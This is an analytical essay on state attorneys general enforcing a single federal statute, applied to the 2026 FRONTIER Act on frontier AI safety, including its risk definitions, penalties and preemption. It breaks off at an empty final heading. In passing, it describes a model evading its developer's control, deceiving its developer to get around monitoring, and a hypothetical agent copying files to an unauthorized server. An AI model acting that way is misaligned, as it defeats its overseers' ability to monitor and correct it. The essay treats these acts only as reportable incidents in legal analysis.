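# State enforcement of a single federal standard and the meaning of AI safety duties

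## What does it mean for many states to enforce one federal rule?

Congress often writes one rule for the whole United States and lets several officials sue people who break it. Under concurrent enforcement, a federal agency and each state's attorney general can bring separate cases under the same statutory text. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* (Lemos and Young, 2018) describes the practice as pervasive, from antitrust to consumer protection to environmental law. *State Attorney General Enforcement of Federal Statutes* (Andrews, 2024), compiled for the Ohio attorney general's office, goes through the federal code title by title and lists the provisions that states can enforce.

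A single agency can adopt one interpretation of a statute and require its staff to follow it, but fifty state attorneys general have no common superior who could do the same. If they interpret the statute differently, a company that operates nationwide could face several versions of a duty that Congress wrote as one. The risk is presumably greatest where the wording is loose, as in parts of the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill on the safety of the most capable AI models.

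### State attorneys general

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and typically controls all litigation involving the state. Attorneys general often have little to do with ordinary crime, since local prosecutors belong to the attorney general's office only in Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island (Lama, *State Attorneys General*, 2019). Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The governor appoints one in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses in Tennessee. *Does Method Matter?* (2025) notes that elected attorneys general are more likely than appointed ones to run for higher office afterwards.

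Elections for state attorney general used to attract little attention. There were twelve Republican attorneys general in 1999 and twenty-seven by 2018, and Lemos and Young attribute part of the change to organized fundraising. The Republican Attorneys General Association raised $470,000 in 2002 and $16 million in 2014.

The offices themselves grew earlier. Between 1970 and 1989, the average number of lawyers in one rose from 51 to 148, and the median budget rose from about $612,000 to $9.9 million. Those figures are old, and present resources look uneven. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, describes the offices as often underfunded, while the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026), reports increased funding, especially in California and New York. To stretch its resources,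 a small office can join a multistate action, in which several attorneys general investigate, sue or settle together, or hire private lawyers who take a share of the winnings instead of a fee. In many states, the office can also keep some of the money it recovers, which helps pay for later cases.

### How a state comes to sue under a federal statute

The most direct way to let states enforce a federal rule is to authorize it in the statute. Section 24 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, lets state attorneys general enforce some of its provisions. The state must give written notice before it acts, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *State Attorney General Enforcement under the CPSA*. A 1976 antitrust statute lets states sue on behalf of their residents for three times the damage done. Such a suit is called *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"), after a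 royal prerogative that American courts turned into a state's right to protect the well-being of its people. Virtually every Congress in the two decades before 2011 enacted new provisions for state enforcement.

Other statutes don't mention attorneys general but let any injured "person" sue, and courts have often allowed a state to sue under such language on behalf of its residents. Most federal environmental statutes go further and contain citizen-suit provisions, which a state can use like anyone else.

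A state can sometimes enforce federal law without authorization from Congress. Lehner (2018), in *Dissenting by Enforcing*, shows how this works in California, where a consumer protection statute forbids any "unlawful" business practice and the courts count a breach of federal law as unlawful. The attorney general can therefore sue in state court, under the state statute, over what is in substance a breach of federal law, and seek up to $2,500 per violation. New York has a similar law.

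States face fewer obstacles in court than private plaintiffs do. Courts have declined to apply class action rules to state suits or to hold states to arbitration clauses that their residents signed. *State Officers and the Enforcement of Federal Law* (Nugent 2024) describes a more basic, unresolved dispute over whether the Constitution allows states to enforce federal law at all. One side holds that state officers who enforce federal law are using federal executive power, and may do so only as long as the President allows it. If so, a President could presumably stop a state's suit, and states would lose much of the independence described below.

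Concurrent enforcement of a federal law is easy to confuse with states passing and enforcing their own laws. When two legislatures write different privacy statutes, nobody expects the texts to mean the same thing. The tobacco cases of the 1990s led to a settlement that forty-six states joined, worth more than $200 billion, which regulated cigarette marketing across the country, but the claims rested mainly on state law. A single attorney general can enforce both kinds of law. *In Defense of State Enforcement* (Conrad, 2020) explains that in antitrust, an attorney general can sue under the federal statutes and separately under the state's own.

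States also sue the federal government, either to block a federal policy or to force one. Greg Abbott, as attorney general of Texas, described his working day as going to the office, suing the federal government and going home. In concurrent enforcement, the defendant is usually a company, and the state takes the side the federal agency would take. The motives can still overlap. Lehner's title refers to attorneys general who enforce a federal law because the President has decided not to.

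### What can differ when the words are the same

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour," from standards, such as "drive with reasonable care." The legislature decides in advance what a rule requires, but with a standard somebody has to judge afterwards whether a given driver met it.

An officer enforcing a speed limit can choose whom to stop, but the sign already defines the violation. An officer enforcing a standard such as reasonable care has to decide what care required on that road, in that fog, and then persuade a court. One officer may honestly think 40 was too fast where another thinks 50 was fine. The difference is one of degree, since even a speed limit can raise doubts, such as whether it binds an ambulance, but whoever enforces a standard has to help decide what the law means.

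When several enforcers apply the same text, three things can vary: how often and how severely each one acts (enforcement intensity), what each one says the words require in a given case (its reading), and the meaning a court finally adopts. The court's meaning is also a reading, but it has the force of a judgment, and it may be one that no enforcer argued for.

The intensity of enforcement affects compliance even when everyone agrees on what a rule means. Suppose breaking a rule carries a $100,000 penalty and complying costs $5,000. If the chance of a suit is one in a hundred, the expected penalty is $1,000, and a company that cares only about money will break the rule. If the chance is one in five, the expected penalty is $20,000, and the same company will comply. An essay from the Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, describes the extreme case, in which staff cuts leave federal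 statutes legally binding but no longer governing anyone in practice.

Suppose a federal statute says that companies renting out electric scooters must keep them "reasonably safe to ride", and that a federal agency and every state can enforce it. The agency interprets this as requiring monthly brake inspections. Oregon and Georgia agree, but Oregon sues nine companies in a year and asks for heavy penalties, while Georgia sends two warning letters. A scooter company has much more to fear in Oregon, even though the two states interpret the rule the same way and differ only in how intensively they enforce it.

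Then Vermont's attorney general sues a company that inspects monthly, arguing that reasonable safety requires weekly inspections. Vermont now reads the rule differently from Oregon and Georgia, and also from the federal agency. If Oregon and Georgia adopt Vermont's reading, the three states agree again, but all three ask for something that the agency does not. The judge in Vermont, meanwhile, may hold that an inspection every two weeks is enough. Or the company may settle first, in which case there is usually no ruling on what the rule means.

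Ten years later, scooter companies everywhere inspect weekly and have fitted brake sensors, because enforcers asked for slightly more in each round of suits. Enforcers now treat a scooter without sensors as unsafe, though Congress has not changed the statute. This gradual change in what people take a duty to require is called drift. It does not depend on disagreement, and a single agency could produce it, but having many enforcers creates more places for it to start.

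### Lemos on enforcement as state power

In *State Enforcement of Federal Law*, Lemos (2011) argued that states are a distinct kind of public enforcer and that the authority to enforce federal law is a distinct kind of state power. Legal scholars had long debated whether public agencies or private plaintiffs make better enforcers, but had mostly treated public enforcement as one thing. In her view, scholars of federalism had missed this power because they tended to equate a state's power with its power to regulate.

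Her argument starts from the observation that a state enforcing federal law can adjust how intensely it enforces and press its own interpretation of the text. It can do both without having any law of its own on the subject. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, stops a state legislature from writing a different duty. But if Congress has authorized state suits, the attorney general can still sue under the federal duty and argue for what it requires. A state can therefore influence policy in a field where it has lost the power to legislate.

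The proviso has limited states in practice. In 2012, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted much of Arizona's effort to step up enforcement of federal immigration law through state legislation.

Lemos then notes that this power goes to state attorneys general, who are generalists and mostly elected, whereas a federal agency is typically run by appointees and staffed by specialists in its statutes. Unlike the state agencies that usually deal with the federal government, attorneys general in most states are independent of both the governor and the legislature, and they may answer to different constituencies. An attorney general may therefore enforce federal law against an industry that the state's legislature has declined to regulate.

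How much state enforcement can shift the law depends on the law's text. Lemos and Young returned to this argument in 2018, writing that the level of enforcement changes what a law means in practice even if its commands are perfectly clear. Where the commands are vague, they add, attorneys general can shape national policy by pushing particular interpretations. They cite antitrust, where state suits helped shape federal doctrine.

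Their other main example is the Clean Air Act. Around 2000, the attorneys general of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut sued coal-fired power plants in Ohio and other upwind states, whose soot and smog drifted east. In Lehner's account, they sued under the citizen-suit provision because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had failed to respond when they asked it to sue or to tighten its regulations. Lehner credits the suits with the billions of dollars' worth of pollution controls that the plants installed and with the EPA's new regulations on upwind emissions. That seems to give the states too much credit, since the federal government was also a plaintiff against Ohio Edison, one of the utilities, and announced the settlement of that case in 2005. Lemos and Young add that within a few weeks the EPA adopted the legal strategy of New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, and brought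 its own suit, which New York joined. The episode is good evidence that a state can change what a federal agency does, but weaker evidence of lasting divergence, because the EPA adopted the state's approach almost at once.

### What is gained and what uniformity loses

The usual argument for letting states enforce federal law is that federal agencies sometimes fail to do so. They run short of staff, change priorities under a new President, or grow too close to the industries they oversee. Rose writes in *State Enforcement of National Policy* that the benefit supporters of concurrent enforcement stress most is that it remedies the last of these problems, under-enforcement by "captured" agencies. When federal agencies cut back in the 1980s, state attorneys general took up antitrust and consumer cases in their place, and Cleary Gottlieb sees the same pattern in 2026.

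Lemos and Young also argue that states compare well with the alternatives, because if states could not sue, unelected class-action lawyers and advocacy groups still would. This argument is persuasive for the many federal statutes that let private parties sue. When a statute does not, the only alternative to state enforcement is enforcement by the federal agency, so states have to be compared with the agency instead.

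Uniformity is the obvious thing at stake in that comparison. Lemos, in *Challenges for Public Enforcement*, says that central control lets public enforcers commit to a consistent approach, which makes the law coherent and predictable in practice. She is contrasting government with private plaintiffs, who cannot control one another, but her reasoning also applies to states enforcing a single federal rule. Even if each attorney general runs a centralized office, no one can decide for all of them which cases to bring, what penalties to seek or which interpretation to press. According to Rose, critics have found that such arrangements create redundant expense, distort policy and reduce democratic accountability.

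The last item seems to conflict with the praise for elected enforcers. An attorney general answers only to one state's voters, but a suit against a national company usually affects other states too. Lemos and Young observe that if New York aggressively pursues Microsoft, Washington, the company's home state, may feel aggrieved. Washington's voters have no say in who becomes New York's attorney general.

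## Which vague AI safety duties might states enforce?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let any state attorney general who signs up sue AI developers under a single federal safety statute, alongside the US Attorney General. Its lead sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's public record of the bill, *US HB9925* (2026).

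The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current two-year term ends in early January 2027. The sponsors may then have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The clauses on state enforcement could change, but the July text is detailed enough to show which duties states would interpret.

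### Which developers and which risks

The bill applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

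A *catastrophic risk* is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition also limits what the model must be doing at the time:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
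- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. It also excludes the risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

The seemingly precise figures describe events that have not happened. Whether a risk is foreseeable and material is a judgment about probability, and two experts could disagree about it after reading the same test results.

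The vaguest standard in the bill is its test for how much protection is enough. The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. A more useful model is therefore allowed to be more dangerous. The definition includes no method for estimating benefits or risk, or for weighing lives against money. Suppose a model has $20 billion of anticipated benefits and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If one assessor puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model passes. If another looks at the same evidence and puts the chance at one in twenty, the expected damage is $50 billion and the model fails.

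### How a state would sue

An attorney general would have to opt in before suing. Opting in would also give the attorney general access to confidential reports of safety incidents and of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. The Commerce Department has some control over this step, because attorneys general opt in "pursuant to" its regulations, and the bill permits but does not require the department to write them. If it never did, a state would presumably have to persuade a court that it could opt in anyway.

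Before filing a case, the state attorney general would send written notice and a copy of the complaint to the US Attorney General. In cases under section 4, which contains the main transparency and reporting duties, the state would also send a copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. There is no waiting period. If the state decides that advance notice is not feasible, it can give notice on the day it files.

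The state could then seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A developer that reported an incident thirty days late could owe up to $30 million. The state could also ask for an injunction, a court order requiring the developer to comply. The state would not have to show that the violation harmed any of its residents, and the bill does not specify which court the state must sue in.

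The US Attorney General would have the right to intervene in the state's case, be heard on any matter in it, and appeal. While a separate federal suit was pending, no state could start a new case against the same defendant over the same violations, and any state case already under way would be paused on those violations. The state case could resume if the federal claims were dismissed "without a binding resolution on the merits". It is unclear whether a consent judgment (a settlement entered as a court order) would count as such a resolution.

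(The clause in section 4 that bars new state suits contains a drafting error. It describes federal suits as arising under a subparagraph that in fact authorizes state suits. The matching clause in section 5 has the right reference, so the intention is plain enough.)

These provisions give the federal government priority over any state, but only if it goes to court. The US Attorney General could not halt a state's case merely by disagreeing with its reading of the law. The Commerce Department, which would write the regulations, would receive notice of some suits but have no right to intervene in them. The bill also does not give any state priority over another, so several could sue the same developer over the same incident and each argue for a different reading of the law.

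Critics have worried more that the federal government could stall state cases. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which covers an earlier draft, describes a federal power to step in at any time and immediately freeze a state's case. The July bill keeps a version of that power, so an administration that wanted to protect a developer could file its own suit and pursue it slowly.

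The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan defended shared enforcement of the earlier draft as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", so that the federal government would not be a single point of failure. Its *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* cites the Clean Air Act and the children's privacy law COPPA as models. State attorneys general have also asked for a role in enforcement. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* describes a letter in which forty of them, from both parties, opposed a federal provision that would have blocked state AI laws. The letter referred to an earlier one recommending a federal framework with concurrent enforcement.

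### Why states would not apply the benefit test

If fifty attorneys general could sue over whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, they would probably reach very different answers. The July bill mostly prevents such suits.

The test matters mainly in section 5, which applies only to very large frontier developers. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private body, to assess whether its precautions achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. The IVO would report at least every six months and list any deficiencies and the corrective actions it recommends. The developer would have fourteen days to describe what it has done or plans to do about them. The IVO would then give its opinion on whether those steps are adequate, and the developer would send the opinion to the Commerce Department.

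An opted-in state could seek section 5 penalties only for breaches of listed duties. A developer breaks the law if it fails to retain an IVO, denies it access to staff and records, or does not file its responses. It also breaks the law if it fails to obtain an extra assessment that Commerce has ordered, does not publish a redacted version of the IVO's report, or materially misrepresents something in its own report to Commerce. Failing to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation is not on the list. If an IVO found that a model's risks outweighed its benefits, and the developer answered every report honestly and on time, a state could not collect a section 5 penalty.

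The IVOs would apply the test instead, under the Commerce Department's supervision. The department could license an IVO only after finding its methods adequate. It would generally have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

A state might still argue that a developer has to carry out what its IVO recommends, because Section 5 refers in passing to developers' "corrective action obligations" and Commerce's regulations must cover the circumstances "mandating corrective action". It could seek an injunction requiring this, since injunctions, unlike penalties, are available for any provision of the section. The developer would answer that the text requires it only to describe its response. The developer seems to have the better argument under the July wording, though a firm regulation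 from Commerce might change that.

### Where section 4 leaves room

Section 4 has no such list, so any violation can lead to a penalty. Its central duty concerns the frontier AI framework, a document in which a large frontier developer sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The developer must publish this document, put it into practice and "comply with" it. The framework must cover the developer's risk thresholds, testing, decisions about release and internal use, outside assessment, cybersecurity, incident response and internal governance. It must also cover how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices.

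It is hard to say which practices count as widely accepted in a field with only a handful of leading developers. If three of them run a particular test before each release and two do not, an attorney general could argue either way. The duty itself is also unclear, because the framework must include "information relating to how" the developer incorporates accepted practices. On a narrow reading, a developer complies by describing what it does, however little that is, so a state could use section 4 to demand only a fuller document. On a broad reading, the developer has to follow the accepted practices and violates federal law by omitting one, so a state could use section 4 to demand better safety practices.

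Risk thresholds raise a similar difficulty. Each developer chooses its own, and section 4 does not specify how strict they must be. A state that thought a threshold was too lax would probably have to argue that it departed from accepted practice.

The duty to comply with the framework turns a company's published promises into federal obligations. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that could help make biological weapons until outside experts have tested its safeguards. If it releases one without that testing, an attorney general has little to interpret. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, an attorney general has to argue about what was appropriate, and another may disagree. The duty gives developers a reason to promise less, but perhaps not to promise vaguely, because vague promises leave an enforcer the most to argue about.

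It is also unclear how closely a developer must follow its framework. The duty is to "comply", but the outside auditor that a large frontier developer would hire each year would report whether it has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. One state could treat any deviation as a violation, while another could accept substantial compliance. Opted-in states would receive a copy of the audit report, but developers could redact trade secrets and details of their risk-prevention mechanisms. An attorney general might therefore learn that a company had departed from its framework without learning exactly how.

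Frontier developers of every size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Such incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and "loss of control" of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the deception shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

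The bill does not define loss of control. If an AI agent copied files to a server it was not supposed to reach, and engineers shut it down ten minutes later, California might call that a loss of control, while Texas might say that control is lost only when nobody can stop the model. Even if the two states agreed on what counts as an incident, they could disagree about when the 72 hours begin if an automated monitor flags the behavior on Monday, an engineer reads the alert on Wednesday, and the safety team concludes on Friday that it is serious.

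Several other duties depend on words of degree. A developer must publish a justification within 30 days of a "material" change to its framework, and a new public report when it deploys a model with a "substantial" modification. The definitions replace both words with "significant", which does not help much. A developer may not knowingly make inaccurate statements in its public reports on its models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

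Commerce could settle some of these questions before any state sued. Within 180 days of enactment, it would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks and criteria for material and substantial modifications. The framework duty would start about six months after that, so developers should have the regulations by then if the department met its deadline. A state could still argue that section 4 demands more than the minimum requirements. The bill also does not direct Commerce to explain when a belief becomes reasonable or what "loss of control" means. States may have the most room to interpret the law on those two questions, because they would have little federal guidance.

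### One enforcer for emergency orders

States would have no role in enforcing the bill's strongest power. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90, with renewals. Only the US Attorney General could enforce an order, and only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would also have almost exclusive power to review orders. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

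This arrangement largely removes the risk that states will diverge where a mistake would matter most. But a state might still get a similar result through section 4. If a developer released a model in breach of its own framework, an opted-in state could ask a court to order compliance, which might mean withdrawing the model. Section 8 is meant to be the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. It is unclear whether a court would let a state do under section 4 what the US Attorney General could not.

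### What the states would lose

In exchange for this enforcement role, states would give up much of their power to write their own rules. The preemption clause bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The part on incident reporting protects every AI developer, including those too small to have a federal duty to report. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases of AI systems.

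This is close to the situation Lemos described, in which a state loses the power to write a duty but can still argue about what the federal one requires. The word "new" is ambiguous, though. It could mean anything state law requires beyond the federal duties, in which case a state might still enforce the parts of its own statute that match them. The sponsors evidently want to displace those parts too. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique of the bill, their summary lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would displace.

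A developer might also use the clause against a state that reads section 4 broadly, arguing that a reading which goes beyond the federal text is itself a new obligation. The state would reply that it was enforcing a law Congress wrote. That seems the stronger position, but developers would still have an argument to make in court.

### What changed from the June draft

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft also covered AI education, layoffs, cybersecurity and research, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. The July bill kept the frontier safety provisions but changed many of them.

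| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months |
| Who must hire an IVO | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers only |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model |
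| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Preemption | Laws that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years | Three listed subjects, with no end date |

State enforcement survived the revision, but the loss of whistleblower protection could weaken it in practice. An attorney general who receives a redacted audit report may need an employee to explain what happened. Members of the public, including employees, could still report incidents confidentially to Commerce, and opted-in states would receive those reports. But as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, nothing in the July bill would stop a company from firing the employee afterwards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes a similar complaint.

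The July bill's preemption clause covers a narrower subject than the June draft's, but it is permanent. The Institute for Law & AI had called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written, partly because it wanted narrower preemption. The July bill only partly meets that objection. States that disliked how the federal duties worked could not count on getting their legislative power back after three years.

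### State laws and rival federal bills

Much of section 4 comes from state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. All of them use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require large developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents. California allows 15 days for a report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, the deadline the July bill adopted. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires outside audits but has no licensing system for the auditors.

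When a state law is vague, only that state's officials and courts interpret it. If similar words were in a federal statute, every attorney general who opted in could interpret them. California's attorney general might apply a reading developed under SB 53, while New York's might apply a different one developed under the RAISE Act. Such differences would be hard to reconcile with the sponsors' aims. Obernolte promised "clear rules of the road" for developers, and the sponsors' summary mentions avoiding a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

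The shared wording may also limit how widely interpretations could vary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does. Developers have some experience with such duties, and a state that wanted to read them much more broadly would have to explain why the federal version meant more than the state laws it was modeled on.

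Other bills in Congress would create different duties. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five major federal proposals on chatbots alone. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, says her broad bill would place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. That duty is much looser than anything in section 4. It is not limited to catastrophic risk, and "foreseeable harm" could cover anything from bad medical advice to fraud. An attorney general with the power to enforce it could challenge how a company designs its products. Under the FRONTIER Act, disputes would more often be about what the company had published, promised or reported.

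## Why would readings of one rule spread apart or come together?

If the FRONTIER Act became law as introduced, each attorney general would have to work out what "loss of control" of a model means and which safety practices are "widely-accepted". Some pressures would push their readings apart, and others would bring them together. Even if the readings stayed far apart, developers might all follow the strictest one.

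### What pushes readings apart

Two enforcers can disagree about the same law even when they belong to the same government. *State Enforcement in a Polycentric World* (Hyman and Kovacic, 2020) describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which share responsibility for antitrust law, disagreed about the chip company Qualcomm. The FTC sued in 2017 over Qualcomm's patent licensing and won in 2019. Toward the end of the trial proceedings, the Justice Department warned the judge against severe remedies. After the ruling, it persuaded an appeals court to suspend several of the remedies and attacked the FTC's whole theory of the case.

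Officials' usual work seems to shape what they find sensible. Hyman and Kovacic also recount that during the drafting of the federal health privacy regulations, health department staff put medical privacy first, while Justice Department staff put police investigations first. Attorneys general are generalists, but their offices have habits too. An office that mostly pursues deceptive advertising may treat a developer's safety framework as claims to consumers and ask whether they were true, while one with a strong cybercrime unit may treat it as a security plan and ask whether it would work.

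Attorneys general also read the rule differently because their voters differ. An attorney general in a state where AI companies employ many people has a reason to accept a modest framework, while one whose voters mostly fear the technology has a reason to call it inadequate.

The effects of differences in expertise and budget are harder to predict. Judging whether a developer properly tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons takes specialists, and a small office may have none. It might accept the developer's explanation. Or it might read the rule strictly and treat every departure from a published framework as a violation, because then it wouldn't have to show that the departure was dangerous.

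Attorneys general also have a political incentive to pursue new readings. Applying a familiar reading may win a penalty, but establishing a stricter one may also win national attention, which helps an attorney general who plans to run for governor. If the new reading fails on appeal years later, that official may already have left office.

The cases that reach the public probably make attorneys general as a group look stricter than they are, because an attorney general who thinks a duty is modest and that developers are meeting it doesn't file a case.

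### What brings them together

Appeals courts are the most obvious means of bringing readings together. When one interprets a phrase, the federal trial courts beneath it must follow that interpretation, and attorneys general who sue in those courts have little reason to keep arguing for a reading it has rejected. But an appeals court can rule only on disputes that someone pursues as far as an appeal.

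Copying can bring readings together faster. One office might take months to write a complaint about a new kind of safety failure, while another could adapt it in a few days and would adopt the first office's reading in doing so. Dishman (2019) notes that attorneys general can piggyback on one another in multistate actions, much as other enforcers routinely do. Offices that negotiate jointly also have to present the company with one set of demands. The shared reading isn't necessarily a good one, since the first office to file may have been the boldest or just the quickest.

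Enforcers may also converge because they consult the same outside source. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, describes a standard that forbids releasing "hazardous substances" into the water supply without listing them. If everyone knows that a court will probably rely on a recent government study of those substances, the standard works almost like a rule.

The Commerce Department's regulations could do the same for parts of the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Trahan's office calls the department's rulemaking authority "narrow" in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but that authority does cover minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A respected industry test might work as well as a regulation if attorneys general and judges all expected one another to use it. "Loss of control" has no such reference point yet, so readings of it seem more likely to stay apart.

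Lastly, a frontier model is hard to vary by state. A scooter company can inspect its brakes weekly in Vermont and monthly in Georgia, but an AI developer trains one model for the whole country, publishes one framework, and sends one report of each incident to the Commerce Department. Its conduct therefore has to be the same in every state, even if the officials judging it never agree.

### An illustration: one model and fifty demands

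Suppose each state demands a level of risk mitigation from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the most anyone could ask). Each state's demand is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range and is independent of the others. A developer that releases one model nationwide and decides to satisfy every state must meet the highest demand.

The chance that a single state's demand is at most *x* is *x*, so the chance that all *N* states' demands are at most *x* is *x*ᴺ. The highest demand therefore averages *N*/(*N*+1).

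| Enforcers | Average demand | Expected highest demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

As the number of enforcers grows, the developer does more because a larger group is more likely to include a demanding state, not because any state becomes stricter. Most of the increase comes early, so if only ten states opted in, the effect would be nearly as large as with fifty. The effect also doesn't depend on one very strict state, since the expected highest demand would fall only to 0.96 if the strictest of fifty states stopped enforcing.

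The assumptions are crude, and some exaggerate the effect. For example, states don't form their views independently. If they split into two camps, perhaps along party lines, each with one reading, there would in effect be two enforcers and the figure would drop to 0.67.

Many states might also never sue. If only a random five did, the expected demand on the developer would be 0.83. But the states that sue may well be the ones with the strictest readings. If only the five strictest sue, the expected demand is still 0.98.

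Courts could make a bigger difference. If judges cut any demand above 0.7 back to 0.7, the developer would end up almost exactly at 0.7 with fifty states enforcing the rule, but would average about 0.46 with a single enforcer. With many enforcers, conduct would rise to whatever limit the courts set, and that limit would matter much more than the number of states.

The illustration also assumes that demands differ only in strictness, so that meeting the strictest one satisfies everyone. Some demands might conflict. One attorney general could argue that accepted practice requires giving outside testers direct access to a model's weights, while another argues that proper cybersecurity forbids it. The developer could not satisfy both and would need a court or the Commerce Department to choose.

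Developers' behavior alone doesn't show whether enforcers agree. Suppose every developer starts the 72-hour reporting clock when an automated monitor first flags a problem. All fifty attorneys general may have concluded that the law requires this, which would be convergence by agreement. Or only California's may have, and developers may have decided that arguing with California wasn't worth the trouble, which would be convergence on the strictest demand.

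In both cases, the industry gets one predictable practice, which is much of what the bill's sponsors want. But in the second, forty-nine states have not accepted the reading, and some may think it wrong.

### Why a developer might give in to a weak reading

The limit set by courts protects a developer only if the developer is willing to go to court. Suppose a state reads the Act as requiring a safety test that the developer hasn't run. The test would cost $10 million, and the developer's lawyers put the state's chance of winning at 20 percent. Penalties run up to $1 million a day, so losing a dispute that covers 90 days (a figure chosen for illustration) could cost $90 million. The expected penalty is 20 percent of that, or $18 million. A developer that cares only about money would therefore run the test, even though the state would probably lose in court.

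On these numbers, giving in is cheaper than fighting whenever the state's chance of winning is above 11 percent. Each day the developer holds out adds $200,000 to the expected penalty, which would reach $73 million after a full year.

The threat is so large because the bill counts penalties by the day. IAPP's *A View from DC*, a commentary from a privacy professionals' association, notes that the June draft allowed penalties per violation per day, whereas state AI laws cap total liability. The July bill kept the daily count. With a total cap of $1 million, the expected penalty in the example would be $200,000, and the developer would presumably fight.

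The calculation probably overstates the pressure in one respect, because $1 million a day is the maximum penalty. A judge who thought the question was close might impose a tenth of that, which would reduce the expected penalty to $1.8 million. The developer could also run the test while contesting the state's reading. That would stop the daily penalties, but the developer would still have to pay for the test.

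The developer might have to spend the $10 million more than once. If the state's reading required the same test for each of five new models a year, the developer would spend $50 million annually and might willingly pay for a lawsuit that could end the requirement. It might also fight to discourage the next attorney general. So developers seem most likely to contest readings that are expensive and lasting, and to accept cheap ones, which could then accumulate for years without any court having approved them.

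A second state makes the decision harder. If a developer defeats one state in court, a state that took no part in the case can generally raise the same argument elsewhere. If five states sued in turn, each with an independent 20 percent chance of winning, the chance that at least one would win is 67 percent. That figure overstates the developer's risk, because judges read one another's opinions and a few early losses by states would weaken the later cases.

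### How vagueness changes compliance

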